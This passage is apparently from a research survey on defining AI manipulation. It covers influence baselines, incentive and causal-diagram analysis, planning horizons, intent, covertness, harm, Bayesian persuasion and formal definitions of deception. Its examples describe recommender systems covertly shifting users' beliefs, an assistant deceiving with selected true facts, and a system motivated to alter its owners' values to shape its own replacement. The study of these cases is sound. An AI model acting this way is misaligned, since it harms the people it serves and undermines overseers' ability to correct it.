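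A reader of Harms's proposal objected that it would also stop a system from defending people against manipulation by others, probably even when they ask for it, as in the case of the requested shield. If the propaganda would give the woman a 60% chance of joining the movement and the assistant's shield lowers that to 10%, the total variation distance is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.58. The assistant therefore loses 42% of its score, about five times the penalty for the conspiracy feed.

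Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse than the reader had described. The system also couldn't let people protect themselves with general tools, such as a fortress it had built for them. In an extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of the outsiders it had kept away. In our example, the assistant could bring the distance back to 0 by blocking the propaganda and then converting the woman itself half the time.

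Using inaction as the baseline has another odd consequence over long periods, which Harms also described. If an AI system did nothing, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, the baseline includes that change, and the first system has an incentive to cause it.

A year later Harms withdrew the whole formula because he had found a separate mistake in the empowerment term, which could reward a system for ruining the world. Correcting that mistake would not solve the problems with the shield or the talk on philosophy, which come from the comparison with inaction.

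### Doing nothing for one step

Harms answered the objection about the shield by shortening the period of inaction used in the comparison. In this version, the system has a one in 10^30 chance each minute of freezing and doing nothing for that minute, and we ask how the person's values would differ if it froze now. The woman's views will hardly change in one minute without her shield, so the assistant can provide it, and can also build her a fortress if she asks. Although no single minute makes much difference, over the years her values may move far from where they would have been if the assistant had never acted.

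Shortening the comparison also protects the vase. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase would stay off if the agent did nothing for a moment, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The drawback is that the baseline resets at every step to the person's current state. A patient manipulator can therefore produce a change of any size through enough small, permitted steps. In the drift model from the previous section, four conspiracy videos raised the man's interest in conspiracies from 0.2 to 1.01, in rises of about 0.10, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.34. A limit of 0.35 per video would allow all four, even though he ends up five times as interested as he was at the beginning.

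The one-step comparison also ranks some cases backwards. A brainwashing that takes a year may involve very little influence on any one day, whereas the friend changes the woman's mind about the shop with a single sentence. If we count beliefs, the friend's sentence may well be the largest one-step influence on the list.

Checking a person's values only for the current minute also misses delayed effects. For example, an assistant could subscribe someone to a cult's newsletter that won't arrive until next month. We could detect this influence by following two possible futures, one in which the assistant takes out the subscription and one in which it pauses, and comparing the person's values later. But that requires long-range predictions about a person's mind, which the shorter comparison seemed to make unnecessary.

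### Another system, or the request itself

Comparing one system with another has a practical advantage, because we can run the second system and watch what happens. For example, researchers have used a feed that picks videos at random as a baseline in simulations of recommender systems.

This kind of baseline gives the best account of Dora, who saw reviews only of restaurant B and ended up expecting a 5 from it and a 6 from restaurant A. Compared with inaction, the acquaintance changed only her belief about B, and he made it accurate. But if he had picked reviews at random from both restaurants, and she had read enough of them, she would have expected a 3 from A and a 5 from B. Compared with that, her belief about B is correct and her belief about A is three points too high. The random baseline therefore shows that he did wrong by leaving her mistaken about A.

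However, a random selection is only as neutral as the collection it draws on. If a third of the videos on a platform are conspiracy videos, a random feed will show them a third of the time, and a company that matches that feed will have no influence by this measure. An earlier version of the same system is a worse baseline. If Janice's father makes her feel guilty before every holiday, this year's guilt trip is no departure from last year's. As with the one-step comparison, a company that compares each new feed only with the previous one can also change its users' preferences a lot over ten years through small steps.

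The remaining candidate came up in the discussion of Harms's proposal. A reader suggested that a system could consider how much each way of carrying out an instruction would influence the person, and prefer a way with a typical amount of influence. Someone who asks for a philosophy lesson expects to come away thinking differently about some things. The system shouldn't try to prevent that change or add to it through subtle framing. If it can't tell how much influence the person wants, it should ask.

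This is the only baseline in the table that gives the right answer for both the philosophy lesson and the shield. Of the cases in the table, it fails only on the closed shop, because the woman never asked her friend for anything. We could fix this by allowing for the advice that friends normally volunteer, but then the baseline would depend on custom as well as on requests, and customs can be bad. For example, if every app on the market is designed to be addictive, an addictive app has no more influence than its users would expect.

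Harms thought the suggestion was promising but offered a counterexample in which a propagandist gives resources to any AI system that brainwashes people into holding certain values. If a student's request to learn philosophy permits a set amount of influence, the system could use it to instill the propagandist's values and collect the resources. The student's views would change by the expected amount, but toward the values the propagandist rewards. Harms concluded that the system would have to use its influence in a more "central" way, meaning one typical of philosophy lessons. That seems right, but we can't determine which ways are typical from any measure of distance.

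### Whether a change of belief counts

The results so far depend on counting beliefs, as does Byrnes's objection that even true facts can change what people want. If a system is penalized for every such change, it has a reason not to tell anyone anything.

Harms replied that he meant only *terminal values*, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans and subgoals that serve them. The woman who stays at home still wants bread as much as before, so his penalty would not stop a system from telling her that the shop is closed. But he also worries about an AI system that warps his values by telling him a series of true facts.

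His reply, that only terminal values count, deals with the closed shop, but it also implies that Dora's acquaintance had no influence on her. Dora wants a good dinner both before and after she reads the reviews, and only her beliefs change. The father's guilt trip may not count as influence either, because Janice probably cares as much about Brazil and about her parents as she ever did. If we include changes in beliefs and emotions, Dora's acquaintance and Janice's father both count as influences, but so does the friend with his news about the shop.

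The restriction also requires a clear line between terminal values and everything else. When someone stops eating eggs after learning how a farm treats its hens, she may have acquired a new concern for animals, or she may always have had that concern and only now seen that it applied. A record of people's choices does not settle which happened, as the rival accounts of the gardening man showed. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in the cognitive state θ, so by their definition the friend influences the woman. They don't claim that all influence is bad, so this is not an objection to their definition.

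### Why the trainer and the feed come out equal

The model of the AI personal trainer is mathematically identical to Bob's, so the tired woman's trajectories have the same probabilities as his. The trainer's influence on her therefore equals the feed's influence on Bob under any measure of distance. But many people who object to the feed's influence would welcome the trainer's. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

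Barnhill considers it manipulation to make Janice feel guilty about the holiday, but not about the embezzled money. The guilt might be just as strong in both cases and might change her mind to the same degree, so we cannot explain the distinction by measuring how far her mind moved.

A rule that forbids all influence may make an agent safe, but it also severely limits how much the agent can help. Carroll and colleagues examine an objective under which the agent maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment, judged by the preferences the person has at that moment, but may use only policies that leave the probability of every trajectory the same as under inaction. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing. Even where the agent can do more, it cannot help people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone, which would rule out a good deal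 of teaching and therapy.

Byrnes makes the same complaint about penalties on an AI system's overall impact, which someone might propose on the grounds that changing a person's goals has unusually large effects later on. Good advice also changes goals, so a limit on influence would treat an excellent teacher much as it treats a cult.

A departure from a baseline measures how much an agent changed someone, once we have chosen what to compare and what counts as a change. We need that information if we suspect a feed of manipulation, because a feed that changed nothing can hardly have manipulated its users. But we cannot judge from the size of the departure whether the agent did anything wrong, even when the departure is small, as with Janice's cancelled holiday. To distinguish the trainer from the feed, we need facts that are not in the trajectories, such as what each was trying to achieve.

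## Definitions by incentive, intent and concealment

The AI personal trainer and the conspiracy feed change people by the same amount, so anyone who objects only to the feed has to ask why each system acts as it does. We would ask about a person's motives. A program may not have any, but its makers trained it to raise some score, and we can work out which behaviour raises that score most.

### When an objective rewards influence

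Carroll and colleagues define an *incentive for influence* as a property of an objective. The incentive exists if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. If π* stands for a best policy, the condition is

P(trajectory | π*) ≠ P(trajectory | π_noop) for every π*

As we saw earlier, if we score each of Bob's three evenings by the preferences he has at the time, always showing him conspiracies earns 100 points, doing nothing earns 30, and the six ways of mixing the two earn at most 10. The only optimal policy turns Bob into a believer, so this objective creates an incentive for influence.

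Suppose a company scores its feed only by how quickly pages load, and all pages, including a blank one, load equally quickly. A feed that converts Bob gets the top score, but so does a feed that does nothing. There is no incentive to convert Bob, because not every top-scoring feed does so.

An incentive also depends on what the system can do. A feed that could not change Bob's mind would have no incentive to influence him under any objective. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour either, because a poorly trained system may never discover the best policy.

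### Incentives in a causal diagram

Many researchers study incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, which is a drawing of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. It has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what the agent's makers trained it to increase, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. For the gardening man's feed over two evenings, the decisions are Monday's video and Tuesday's video, the utilities are the minutes he watches each evening, and the structure nodes are his tastes on each evening. The arrows are:

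- Monday's tastes → Monday's video, because the feed responds to what he likes
- Monday's tastes and Monday's video → Monday's minutes
- Monday's tastes and Monday's video → Tuesday's tastes
- Tuesday's tastes → Tuesday's video
- Tuesday's tastes and Tuesday's video → Tuesday's minutes

One path through this diagram runs from Monday's video to Tuesday's tastes and on to Tuesday's minutes, so the feed can raise its score by changing his tastes. In 2021, Tom Everitt and his co-authors called this an *instrumental control incentive* over his tastes. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over X if being able to set X separately from its action could change its score. If we erased the arrow from Monday's video to Tuesday's tastes, the feed could still use information about his tastes to score higher, but it could not gain by changing them.

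Such a path can exist within a single interaction. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people usually read a post before they decide whether to "like" it. A post that makes the reader more emotional may earn more likes, so there is a path from the post through the reader's state of mind to the feedback.

The two kinds of incentive can come apart. Over two evenings, the best policy for Bob is to do nothing, which earns 20, so there is no incentive for influence. But suppose the system could also set Bob's mind directly. It could leave him alone on the first evening for 10 points, make him a believer overnight, and show him conspiracies on the second evening for 100. That makes 110, so there is an instrumental control incentive over his mind. (Everitt and his co-authors defined the term for a single decision, so this stretches it slightly.)

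Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system can have an incentive for influence without having an instrumental control incentive. Their example is an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy picks videos at random, which may well change people, although the system gains nothing from the change. They count such side effects on purpose, because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably less harmful than non-accidental influence.

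That seems a good reason if we want to know whether people will end up changed, but the diagram is more useful for understanding why the system changed them, because it separates influence that helps raise the score from influence that is only a side effect. Drawing the diagram for a real system can be difficult, because it is often unclear what the nodes should be and the system may have learned an incorrect causal model. In 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reported no known work applying these diagrams to language models.

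### How far ahead the system looks

Whether influence raises the system's total score depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its score. Over H evenings, the system scores 10H from Bob if it does nothing and 100H − 200 if it always shows him conspiracies. Compared with leaving him alone, converting Bob loses 110 points on the first evening and gains 90 on each later evening, so it gives a higher total if the horizon is at least three evenings.

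This suggests we could prevent influence by making systems short-sighted. Shortening the horizon does help in some ways. A system trained on five-step episodes cannot learn a plan that takes ten steps, and a plan that loses points at first may not have time to make up the loss.

By contrast, looking further ahead can remove the incentive to use clickbait. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site scores a plain headline at 5 and clickbait at 8. Clickbait disillusions him, so the next day he scores a plain headline at 1 and clickbait at 0. A plain headline then restores his trust. If the site looks only one day ahead, it picks clickbait for the higher score. Over two days, clickbait followed by a plain headline earns 9, while two plain headlines earn 10, so using clickbait lowers the total by a point if another day follows.

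If the site plans for a fixed week, the best plan is six plain headlines followed by clickbait on Sunday, because the plan includes no later day for the clickbait to affect. If the site instead makes a new two-day plan every morning, the best plan always leaves clickbait until the next day, so it never appears. Carroll and colleagues work out both versions, and longer horizons remove clickbait completely only in the second.

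YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues describe the test as a success. But they warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to addict its users, which takes longer than a one-step system's horizon allows. Keeping the horizon short is also difficult, because a company that regularly retrains a one-step feed and keeps whichever version earns most may unknowingly be selecting for gradual influence on users.

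In another of their models, influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but unprofitable from 2 to 5, best from 6 to 15, and unprofitable again from 16 onwards. They also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and never at an even one. That case is contrived, but it shows that neither longer nor shorter horizons are always safer.

### A theorem about long horizons

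Carroll and colleagues prove one general result, for what they call *2-reward* models. In these models, a person has two possible cognitive states, θ_A and θ_B. The person starts in θ_A and can enter θ_B only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation it can reach. The person cannot return to θ_A, and the model is deterministic.

Suppose a person would score their life higher on average after a change in their preferences than they ever could without it. Then a system that maximizes the sum of their scores, each judged by the preferences they have at the time, has an incentive to cause the change if it looks far enough ahead.

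In symbols, let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step, over an endless future, when the agent follows policy π from situation s and cognitive state θ. Let s_0 be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the change, and Π_A the set of policies that never cause the change. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max_{π′ ∈ Π_A} r̄(π′, s_0, θ_A) > ε, with ε > 0

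If it does, there is an incentive for influence at every sufficiently large horizon H.

The reason is the same as in Bob's case. The system loses a fixed number of points by bringing about the change, while the gain grows with every further step and eventually exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If his conversion were permanent, he would average 100 as a believer and 10 otherwise, and the condition would hold by a margin of 90 points.

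The theorem would also hold for a child who rates each day 2 before she learns the piano and 8 for the rest of her life. A far-sighted teacher has an incentive to influence her, just as the feed has one to influence Bob. The theorem is therefore a warning about how much influence to expect from far-sighted systems, whether or not that influence is welcome.

### Four conditions for manipulation

We need further conditions to distinguish the teacher from the feed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, examines four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An early version used the first three to define a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The published version drops that definition and treats the four conditions as parts that people might combine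 into different definitions.

Because of the words "as if", applying the definition requires showing only that the system's behaviour fits the pattern, not that the system has wishes.

The table shows how the four conditions apply to the test cases. A human influencer counts as having an incentive if the influence serves their aims.

| Case | Manipulation? | Incentive? | Intent? | Covert? | Harm? |
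|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed shop | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Philosophy lesson | No | Perhaps | To inform | Partly | No |
| Conspiracy feed | Yes | Depends on the horizon | Depends on the horizon | Yes | Yes, by his original preferences |
| Open guilt trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Selected true facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welcomed brainwashing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, by his original preferences |
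| Requested shield | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

An incentive is, in theory, the easiest of the four to establish, because we can look for a path in a diagram or compute the best policy. But many harmless systems have one. For example, an app that orders maths exercises to improve a pupil's results has an incentive to change the pupil's beliefs, and would be useless without that incentive.

Manipulation may also occur where the diagram shows no path through anyone's mind. A language model trained only to predict text is not rewarded for how readers react, but it can still produce an effective guilt trip if its training data included enough novels.

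### Intent

A feed that converts Bob as part of a plan seems different from one that tries out a random video and happens to convert him. Both may have the same objective, and therefore the same incentive, so *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds intent to distinguish them. It attributes intent to a system if we can understand the system's behaviour as the result of planning how to affect some objective. Even a lookup table could count as having intent if it contained an excellent planner's answers.

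Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a more exact test in 2018. Roughly, an agent that takes action a intends an outcome O if O is part of its reason for choosing a. To check, we imagine that O was going to happen anyway and ask whether some other action a′ would then have been at least as good:

EU(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a) ≥ EU(a)

Here EU is the agent's expected utility. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that makes the difference. Francis Rhys Ward and his co-authors extended the idea from single actions to policies in 2024.

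Over Bob's three evenings, the system earns 100 points by showing him conspiracies every evening. If he were going to be a believer on the second and third evenings whatever the system did, it could earn 210 by leaving him alone on the first evening (10 points) and showing him conspiracies on the other two (200 points). It would then have no reason to show them on the first evening. It therefore showed them that evening to convert him, so by this test it intended the conversion.

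Ashton's definition, which he based on criminal law, is more lenient about evidence. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The two definitions differ on welcome by-products. Suppose a feed shows the gardening man a conspiracy video because he will watch it longest tonight, and also predicts that the video will make him watch more next month. Ashton's conditions count the change in his tastes as intended, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test does not, because the feed would have chosen the same video even if his tastes were going to change anyway.

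To apply either test, we need to know a good deal about what the system predicts and values. Zachary Kenton and his co-authors suggest a more practical approach: change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. Suppose conspiracy videos stopped winning people over and the feed was retrained. If it switched to whatever now won people over, that would strongly suggest it had been aiming to win them over.

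Definitions based on intent have the most trouble with a feed that optimizes only for the current evening. It shows the man conspiracy videos because they hold his attention a minute longer tonight, and it neither predicts nor benefits from what he will want tomorrow. By both definitions, it does not intend to change his tastes. After a few months he still comes to believe the conspiracies, and it would be strange to call this manipulation only if the feed had planned further ahead.

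In the philosopher Marcia Baron's view, a manipulator need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. It is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. That describes the company behind the one-evening feed well, if it knows what such feeds tend to do. Her view puts the blame on the people who run the program rather than on the program, which seems right here, but it gives us no way to test the program's behaviour alone. The law is similarly divided over intent, since market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

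### Covertness and the open guilt trip

The friend who mentions that the shop is closed has an incentive and an intention, since she wants to spare the woman a wasted walk. This definition doesn't count her as manipulative, because she acts openly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* measures covertness by how unaware people are of the specific ways a system is trying to change them.

Researchers could ask people what they have noticed, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and they tend to say yes when asked whether it changed their behaviour in some particular way. A more indirect approach is to test how well people can predict what the system will do, since someone who can predict a feed accurately is harder to steer in secret.

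Janice can predict her father's behavior well and gives in anyway, so his guilt trip cannot be manipulation under the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that a person who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Janice does not assent, so her father must have coerced her.

But the same paper describes coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, which the victim then rationally takes. Janice's father has made no threat, and flying to Brazil is still an acceptable choice for her, even if she would feel bad about it. If she is neither persuaded nor coerced, the natural conclusion is that she is manipulated, and that manipulation can be done openly.

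Janice probably doesn't know exactly how guilt affects her decisions, so a defender could reply that part of the influence stays hidden. But few of us know exactly how a good argument affects us either, and nobody thinks that makes arguments covert.

The same looseness makes the definition hard to apply to software. Most people have no idea how their spam filter was trained or how it decides, and some don't know it is there. The woman who asked an assistant to shield her from propaganda knows roughly what it does, but she can't see the particular messages it removes, because the shield is meant to hide them. Whether the shield is covert depends on whether she has to know the general method or each use of it. A general understanding could reasonably count as enough when she made the request herself, but the definition doesn't specify this.

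Ward and colleagues also start from a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, but their examples of covert means include appeals to a user's biases and emotions. On that reading, Janice's father is covert even though he hides nothing. The definition gives the right answer for him, but only because "covert" now describes how the influence works, whether or not the target notices. One reader of their post objected that anything can appeal to somebody's biases, so which appeals count would depend on social norms.

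### Harm

The one-sentence definition leaves out harm. If it included harm, the maths app would not count as manipulation, and the definition would probably match what most people worry about. Jonathan Richens and his co-authors propose a measure in which an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall had nobody performed it. Dora would have eaten at restaurant B and had a 5, but after reading the selected reviews she ate at A and had a 3, so by this measure the acquaintance harmed her by two points.

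But suppose a strike would have left Janice stranded in an airport for most of her holiday. Her father's guilt trip then left her better off by luck, but he still manipulated her, so harm can't be necessary for manipulation.

The measure also requires a baseline and a decision about whose preferences determine what is better. Dora's case is easy because she wants a good dinner throughout, but Bob before his conversion and Bob after it would disagree about whether it harmed him. The problem is worse in politics. If a platform's users would have drifted left without it, and its feed keeps them where they are, opinions on whether it harmed them will differ for reasons that have little to do with the feed.

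### An adviser who does not mind what you decide

Another proposal keeps intent as a criterion but drops covertness and harm. If people manipulate to get an outcome they prefer, an adviser with no preference about the outcome has no reason to manipulate. The adviser should therefore supply relevant information and be indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. The information may change the person a great deal, but the adviser won't have chosen it to change them in a particular direction.

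This handles several of the test cases well. Dora's acquaintance was not indifferent, because he wanted her to choose restaurant A. Janice's father was not indifferent either, and his being open about it doesn't change that. The assistant that teaches philosophy can be indifferent to which philosophers its user comes to admire.

Byrnes finds the idea attractive but rejects it. He wants advanced AI systems to discover important and surprising truths and explain them to people, and he does not believe anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices confusion and looks for a better explanation, and so is trying to produce a particular belief in the pupil. Beliefs and desires are so closely connected that a teacher who aims at one will affect the other.

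He is surely right that teachers must care about understanding, but this may not defeat the proposal, because they can care whether pupils understand an argument without caring whether they accept it. For example, an examiner can give full marks to a student who explains a theory perfectly but rejects it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether someone intends an effect by asking whether she would still act if the effect were going to happen anyway. Suppose a teacher explains how a farm treats its hens, knowing that many pupils will stop eating eggs. If she would still give the lesson to pupils who were going to stop anyway, because they would not yet understand the farm, she foresees the change in their tastes but does not intend it. A campaigner who wanted only to reduce egg sales would have no reason to teach those pupils. So a teacher can be indifferent to what people want and still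 care what they understand, although an outsider who sees a single lesson may not be able to tell her from the campaigner.

Someone also has to decide what counts as understanding. A reader of Byrnes's post remarked that a conspiracy theorist may be just as patient, as attentive to confusion and as eager for people to see what he takes to be the truth. He might not even care what his listeners do with it. To rule him out, we need the understanding to be correct, but in a real dispute the adviser and the listener may disagree about what is correct.

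A system can also manipulate someone when its objective does not depend on his future preferences. The one-evening feed gets no reward for what the gardening man will want next month, but it still turns him into a believer.

Many honest people are not indifferent. A doctor, for example, wants her patient to take the medicine and says so. Janice's father is not indifferent about either the embezzled money or Brazil, but only the money gives Janice something to feel guilty about.

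## Definitions by how the change is brought about

Perhaps Janice's father manipulates her over the holiday, but not over the embezzled money, because the facts support her guilt only about the money. A definition based on this idea would compare how a person changes with how she would change if she responded well to the reasons in front of her.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation, which it defines as persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The definition can't require conscious scrutiny of everything we hear. As *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, we accept testimony without consciously reasoning about it, and we rely on rules of thumb such as choosing the name we recognise, which is sensible where better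 things tend to be better known. Conscious reasoning doesn't rule out manipulation either, since Tonya deliberates no matter which tactic Irving uses.

### Where the evidence leads

A more exact standard ignores whether the person deliberates and asks where the evidence should take her. For beliefs, *Bayes' rule* gives the answer. Suppose the woman who is going out for bread thinks there is a 10% chance that the shop is closed. This is her *prior*. Her friend would say "it's closed" 90% of the time if it were closed and 1% of the time if it were open. Once the friend has said so, the probability, or *posterior*, is

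(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91

An ideal reasoner would also stay at home. By the rational-updating standard, an agent manipulates someone if it moves their belief away from the one an ideal reasoner would hold, so the friend is not manipulating. The gardening man's feed does manipulate him by this standard. If the makers of the conspiracy videos would make the same claims whether or not the plot existed, their claims are no evidence for it, and an ideal reasoner would believe in it no more than before.

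Bayes' rule applies only to beliefs, so it cannot determine how much weight Janice should give to her parents' fear, or what someone should value after a philosophy lesson.

It also has trouble with Dora, who saw only reviews of restaurant B. If she had no reason to suspect that her acquaintance had picked them to serve his own ends, she updated correctly. We could reply that an ideal reasoner should know how he picked them and so would wonder what the missing reviews of restaurant A said. But a reasoner who knows exactly how someone selects the evidence can still reach the conclusion that person wants.

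### The prosecutor and the rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

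Suppose he designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for a share x of the innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge's posterior is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor chooses the largest x that allows, 3/7. The investigation then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge convicts every time it does.

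The table shows what happens to a hundred defendants, 30 of them guilty.

| | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full information | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's investigation | 30 | 30 | 70 |

No honest investigation could produce more convictions. Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors to average to her prior, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she reached 0.5 in more than 60% of cases, the average would exceed 0.3 even if she were certain of innocence in the rest.

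The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. She reasons correctly, so by the rational-updating standard he has not manipulated her. Yet she convicts twice as many defendants as she would with full information, and her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

The prosecutor avoided tests that could have cleared the innocent defendants because those tests would have informed the judge, who would have wanted them. That is close enough to what Dora's acquaintance did that a definition of manipulation should at least be able to take it into account. We could still follow the standard and call this hard but honest persuasion, since the innocent defendants have the strongest complaint and nobody was trying to change their minds.

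A judge who reasons badly can even do better than one who reasons correctly. Suppose she moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. To bring her from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring an ideal reasoner to 0.7, which he can produce in at most 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of cases. She then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and about 13 innocent ones, and gets 87 of 100 verdicts right. Her caution could hurt her if the investigation were impartial, since she would acquit when the evidence made guilt 60% likely. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reviews the general theory of persuading people who distort Bayes' rule in a consistent way, and reports that no such updating rule dominates another across all persuasion problems.

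*Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a manipulator who changes how likely a person is to recall each piece of evidence. The person knows this and corrects for it. As with the judge, the manipulator cannot move the average posterior. The attempt backfires on people with few memories, because recalling so little despite the prompting is itself evidence against what the manipulator wants them to believe. But the manipulator can make people with many memories arbitrarily confident of something false, even though they update correctly.

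### Full information

The obvious fix is to compare people's beliefs and choices with those they would reach if they had all the facts. No adviser supplies all the facts, so the test has to be whether the advice moves a person towards or away from those fully informed beliefs and choices.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, develops this idea. He calls a person's conditions "semi-ideal" if she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think the question through. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. The Kullback-Leibler divergence could measure the distance between beliefs. For choices, Tarsney asks only whether the statement leads her to an option that she would consider worse, in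 semi-ideal conditions, than the one she would otherwise have taken.

This definition works well on several of the test cases. If Dora had seen every review, she would endorse restaurant B, so the definition counts her acquaintance's influence as manipulation. Janice would probably endorse returning the embezzled money but not cancelling Brazil. The definition therefore distinguishes her father's two guilt trips, which neither covertness nor a measure of distance could do.

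Tarsney has good grounds for not assuming that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well. Suppose a vaccine has a rare side effect, and a man who hears of it will wrongly conclude that vaccines are dangerous. If the aim is to keep his beliefs close to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the evidence, an adviser should hide the side effect from him. Under the rational-updating standard, it can thus be right to deceive people because they reason badly. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are rational, and Tarsney doesn't want the developers or regulators of AI systems to decide that for everyone else.

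However, his definition considers only a statement's effects, so a friend who honestly but mistakenly reports that the shop is closed has made a deceptive statement. Tarsney accepts this kind of result because he wants to protect people from AI systems regardless of what goes on inside them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that such definitions may be suitable for classifying risks but are too coarse to explain behaviour. A language model may repeat a misconception because it is common in the training data, or it may favour a falsehood because the falsehood will mislead. We would presumably correct these two behaviours in different ways.

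The opposite problem arises when a trick leads to a good outcome. If someone exaggerates the benefits of exercise to a woman who would endorse exercising anyway, the exaggeration is deceptive about the benefits but, by this definition, not manipulative about her choice, though many people would say it was both.

The definition may not cover the prosecutor either. Semi-ideal conditions include all available information, but he decides which tests to run, and the result of a test that nobody ran is not available, so the judge already has all the available information. To cover the prosecutor, semi-ideal conditions would have to include information that someone could have obtained, and that has no clear limit.

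Full information is also a laborious standard to apply. Evaluators would need to compare the beliefs and choices people start with, those they reach after talking to an AI system, and those they endorse after long, well-informed study. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model. He suggests training other AI systems to do most of the checking, but somebody would then need to establish that those systems don't mislead people.

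### Deception, and manipulation without it

If the trouble with Tarsney's definition is that it includes honest mistakes, we can add conditions about the speaker. Francis Rhys Ward and his co-authors did so in 2023 in a formal definition of deception, which Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

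1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would act differently if it observed that φ was false. Suppose the friend wants company, so she tells the woman that the shop is closed, although it is open. The woman believes this, because she stays in but would have gone out if she had seen that the shop was open. Later the friend slips out to buy bread there, so the friend doesn't believe what she said. If the friend had been mistaken, she would not have tried the shop, and the third condition would fail.

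The definition doesn't require a lie. Dora's acquaintance showed her the reviews to get her to go to restaurant A. She came to believe that A is better, which is false and which he didn't believe himself. He therefore deceived her with only true statements. The judge, by contrast, has no false belief about the evidence or the odds. She convicts a defendant while thinking there is an even chance that he is innocent.

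Whether the conspiracy feed deceives Bob is less clear. It would show the same videos whether or not the plot existed, so it has no belief about the plot and meets the third condition trivially. The answer then depends on whether it intends to affect what he does, which raises the same difficulties as the feed that plans only for one evening. *AI Deception* (2025) drops intention and looks for signals that systematically induce false beliefs and change what people do to the sender's benefit. But the paper counts a belief as false if it conflicts with the sender's own, even if the belief is true.

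Much manipulation requires no false belief. Janice's parents, for example, really are afraid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists peer pressure and tactics that make Tonya dwell on something she already fears until she changes her mind. Her friends may really disapprove of her, and the danger may be real.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a small formal example in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. A recommender earns 1 point if a user watches what it offers and 0 if not. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the recommender knows which. She watches anything that is addictive or matches her preference. The recommender can therefore earn its point every time by matching her preference or by showing only addictive content, and Ward and colleagues call the second policy manipulative.

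Under the helpful policy, a change in what she likes would change what she watches, but under the addictive policy it would make no difference. A definition based on deception would miss this manipulation because the model contains no beliefs, and a definition based on preference shift would miss it because her preference doesn't change.

### Whether the person still makes a difference

We can measure that difference with *mutual information*, which is how much we learn about one thing by observing another. If the recommender matches the user's preference, we can tell from what it showed her whether she prefers comedy or drama. Distinguishing between two equally likely preferences takes one bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the recommender shows her addictive content whichever she prefers, the mutual information is 0.

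The AI researcher Alex Turner has used this idea to measure how far an AI system allows people to correct it. A person's policy includes what she would do to reprogram the system. His measure is the greatest possible mutual information between her policy now, at time t, and the system's policy at a later time n:

max over p of I(π_t^human ; π_n^AI | s_t, π_t^AI)

Here p is a probability distribution over the policies within her mental reach, and the terms after the bar mean that we already know the current state and the system's current policy. The maximum over p measures how much she could change, however unlikely she is to want to.

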